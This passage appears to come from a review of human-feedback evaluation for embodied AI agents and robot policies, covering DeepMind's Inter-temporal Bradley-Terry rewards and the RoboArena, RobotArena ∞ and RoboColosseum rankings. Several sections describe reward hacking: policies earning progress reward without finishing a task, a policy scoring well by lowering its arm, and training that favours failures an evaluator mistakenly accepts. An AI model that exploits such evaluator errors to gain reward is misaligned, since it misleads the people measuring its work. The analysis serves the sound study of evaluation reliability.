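Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave raters a simpler task, which was to watch five-minute episodes from a later version of the virtual household and click on moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck counted as progress, and wandering into another room counted as a mistake. The DeepMind team did not ask raters to compare whole episodes, because the episodes differed too much in their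 rooms, conversations and tasks.

The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or 14 per episode. Its method, Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, treats each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode:

1. A network gives each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything the agent has seen and heard up to then.
2. If there are only positive marks between moments t₁ and t₂, fitting raises the probability that the later moment is better, using the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of returns. If there are only negative marks, fitting lowers it. The method ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them.
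3. The reward for each step is the change in utility.

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

The rewards over an episode add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. Suppose picking up the duck raises utility by 2 and dropping it lowers utility by 2. An agent that keeps picking it up and dropping it gains nothing overall, which prevents the "positive circuits" that generous praise can create. However, this works only if raters mark the drops. If they mark only the pick-ups, the network can learn to raise utility with every pick-up, because utility depends on the whole history of the episode.

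Abramson and colleagues started with an agent trained by imitation, then continued training it on both imitation and the learned reward. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, this roughly doubled the success rate of imitation alone. In live sessions, people gave the agent instructions and judged it successful 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others. The agent did significantly better than the one trained only by imitation, and finished tasks faster.

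An agent trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tests did well on those tests but poorly on 162 difficult scenarios judged by people. This shows that six hand-written rewards cover little of what people ask for. It doesn't show that human marks are the better reward for a given task, because the six tests covered a much narrower range of instructions.

In a trial on building towers, the team repeated the process. They collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent on the marks, and then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did. Gains elsewhere were larger for movement than for answering questions.

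The marks have weaknesses as a training signal. Episodes had only 1.2 raters on average, so few marks had a second opinion. The method also weights all marks equally, whether the agent wandered into the wrong room or dropped the object it was meant to deliver. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may focus on changes that are easy to judge in the moment. If raters often marked actions like taking a box off a shelf as mistakes, an agent could learn to avoid them even when it needed to reach a duck behind the box.

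### Partial progress on real robots

Progress scores can distinguish policies that never finish a task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned general-purpose robot policies on 100 demonstrations of each task, and operators then checked every attempt against a list of criteria. On a humanoid robot, every policy had a success rate of zero on all five tasks, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

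But partial-progress scores can also make a policy look nearly finished when it has not learned the decisive step. On a task that involved closing a laptop, the MolmoAct2 policy almost closed the lid in 24 of 25 attempts but completed the task in only seven. Its average progress was 80%, but its success rate was 28%. If the progress score were the training reward, a policy could get most of the reward without ever closing a laptop.

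Policies can rank differently on progress and success. When the task was to put a towel in a basket, LingBot-VLA v2 averaged 80% progress and succeeded in 36% of attempts, while GR00T N1.7 averaged 76% progress and succeeded in 56%. Each policy had only 25 attempts, so this reversal may be due to chance. Even so, anyone choosing a policy has to decide whether a half-finished task is useful to the user.

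### RoboArena: seven policies at seven institutions

For policies that can attempt many tasks, a fixed set of tests may cover too little of what they do. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let evaluators choose their own tasks instead. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm to compare seven policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Each comparison worked as follows:

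1. A central server assigned two policies without revealing which they were.
2. The evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction.
3. The robot attempted the task with one policy and then the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The evaluator gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained the choice.

Atreya and colleagues used 612 such comparisons to rank the policies. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats differences between tasks as noise, but when two policies both fail a very hard task, comparing them gives little evidence of which is better. The researchers therefore added hidden groups of tasks that differ in difficulty to the model, and let each policy be stronger in some groups than in others. The fitting procedure infers these groups from the preferences alone.

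To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task. This produced 4,284 attempts, whose average progress scores gave a reference ranking. The rankings from paired comparisons matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a high-quality ranking.

The reference ranking also relies on human judgement, through evaluators' progress scores, so an evaluator who credited a failed grasp could have affected both rankings. The comparison with the conventional test also favours *RoboArena*, because its data came from the same tasks as the reference, and two sevenths of the reference attempts were also used in the *RoboArena* ranking. The study is good evidence that a varied sample of tasks can predict average performance on that range of tasks, but weaker evidence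 that the evaluators judged each attempt correctly.

Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rankings by both progress score and preference. However, a policy that evaluators prefer because it looks confident is not necessarily safer.

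### RobotArena ∞: crowd workers and written reasons

Running real robots takes a lot of labour, so Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, had crowd workers judge simulated attempts. The researchers used software to turn videos of real robots into simulated scenes, then ran six policies in them. In each comparison, a worker watched two policies attempt the same task from the same starting position, chose one or called a tie, and explained the answer in writing. The researchers ranked the policies using 8,749 comparisons.

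Jangir and colleagues say that requiring workers to write a reason made their judgements more accurate, but in the main text they give no figures for the improvement and do not explain how they measured it. The claim is plausible because workers have to watch closely enough to name a difference. But the requirement might also lead them to favour differences that are easy to describe, such as a dropped carrot, over subtler ones, such as a slightly unsteady grip.

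The crowd's ranking of the six policies exactly matched one based on scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model. The model estimated task progress throughout each attempt, and the researchers averaged its estimates over the last 30% of the video. Two random rankings of six policies would match one time in 720. The match is more convincing than agreement between two judges who saw only the same video, because the model also received data on the positions of the robot and objects, which the workers did not have.

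However, matching rankings do not show that people and the model agreed on individual attempts. Jangir and colleagues describe scenes in which a policy called Octo earned a high score from the model by simply lowering its arm, because the target object happened to be in the way. A few such mistakes may not change a policy's place in the ranking, but they would be harmful if the scores were used as rewards.

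The simulated results may also differ from performance on real robots. The researchers checked this with three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on a real robot, and the third, Octo, failed in both. The agreement is encouraging, but the test is too small to validate the full ranking.

### RoboColosseum: stable rankings that depend on the robot

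Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger study of 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They tested eight systems on four types of robot. Paid operators recorded which system did better, how much progress each made and how difficult the task seemed on a scale from 1 to 10.

The main ranking uses success or failure instead of the operators' preferences. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that estimates a policy's ability and a task's difficulty together:

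P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Failure by both policies suggests that the task is hard, and success by both suggests that it is easy, but a plain comparison could record a tie in either case. The operators' difficulty ratings provide a starting estimate, which can be revised using the results. Smoother or faster movement improves a policy's ranking only if it leads to more successes.

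The system also needed fewer comparisons when it favoured pairs of policies whose relative strength was uncertain. It reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 when it chose pairs uniformly. These figures measure how quickly the ranking settled, not whether the operators' judgements were right.

A stable ranking may also apply only to the conditions under which it was measured. After fine-tuning, GR00T N1.7 led on the SO-101, a low-cost arm, with an average success rate of 82%, against 78% for π0.5. On the Franka arm, π0.5 achieved 84% and GR00T 42%. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.24 across the robots. The tasks also differed between robots, so these results don't show how much of the difference was due to the robot. Rankings before fine-tuning also poorly predicted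 rankings afterwards.

### Why a ranking can tolerate errors that harm a reward model

A ranking combines many judgements of each policy, so random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose policy A does better than policy B on 60% of tasks, and evaluators name the wrong winner 20% of the time. A then wins 56% of comparisons:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A single comparison therefore identifies the better policy only slightly more often than a coin toss would. If errors are independent, the better policy would win the majority of 101 comparisons about 89% of the time, and the majority of 501 more than 99% of the time. In *RoboArena*, each policy took part in about 175 comparisons on average. The ranking required only estimates of how seven policies differ overall, not of how good every attempt was.

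The same averaging explains how DeepMind's evaluator could distinguish agents while judging individual episodes badly. Suppose an evaluator accepts 75% of successes and 50% of failures, a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. If one agent succeeds 57% of the time and another 37%, the evaluator will accept about 64% of the first agent's episodes and 59% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but with 10,000 episodes per agent it is far too large to be due to chance. The order is right as long as the evaluator makes each kind of error at the same rate for both agents.

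A reward model also averages errors to some extent, because it learns from many labels on similar behaviour. But it has to score particular behaviours, and the policy changes in response to those scores. Suppose the failures the evaluator accepts share a visible feature, such as the right object ending up near the wrong piece of furniture. A policy that always fails in this way would score 100%, while one that always succeeds would score 75%. Training would favour the failing policy, even though the same evaluator ranked the original agents correctly.

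Random errors in the learned reward become more harmful as the search covers more behaviours. Suppose all the behaviours are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be too high by 1.35 among seven behaviours and by 3.24 among 1,000. Comparing seven finished policies gives few chances to pick an overrated one, but reinforcement learning tries new behaviour throughout training and repeats whatever scores well.

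Systematic errors can still distort a ranking if they favour one policy, as a misleading camera view would favour the hovering hand. The *RoboArena* evaluators were partly protected against this because they ran the robots themselves and could inspect the scene, unlike crowd workers watching videos. The policies had also learned from recorded demonstrations, not from these evaluators' preferences, so training had not taught them to exploit the evaluators' mistakes. Developers could weaken that protection by repeatedly adjusting their policies to win the comparisons, and Atreya and colleagues warn that a ranking may become less reliable once it becomes a target.
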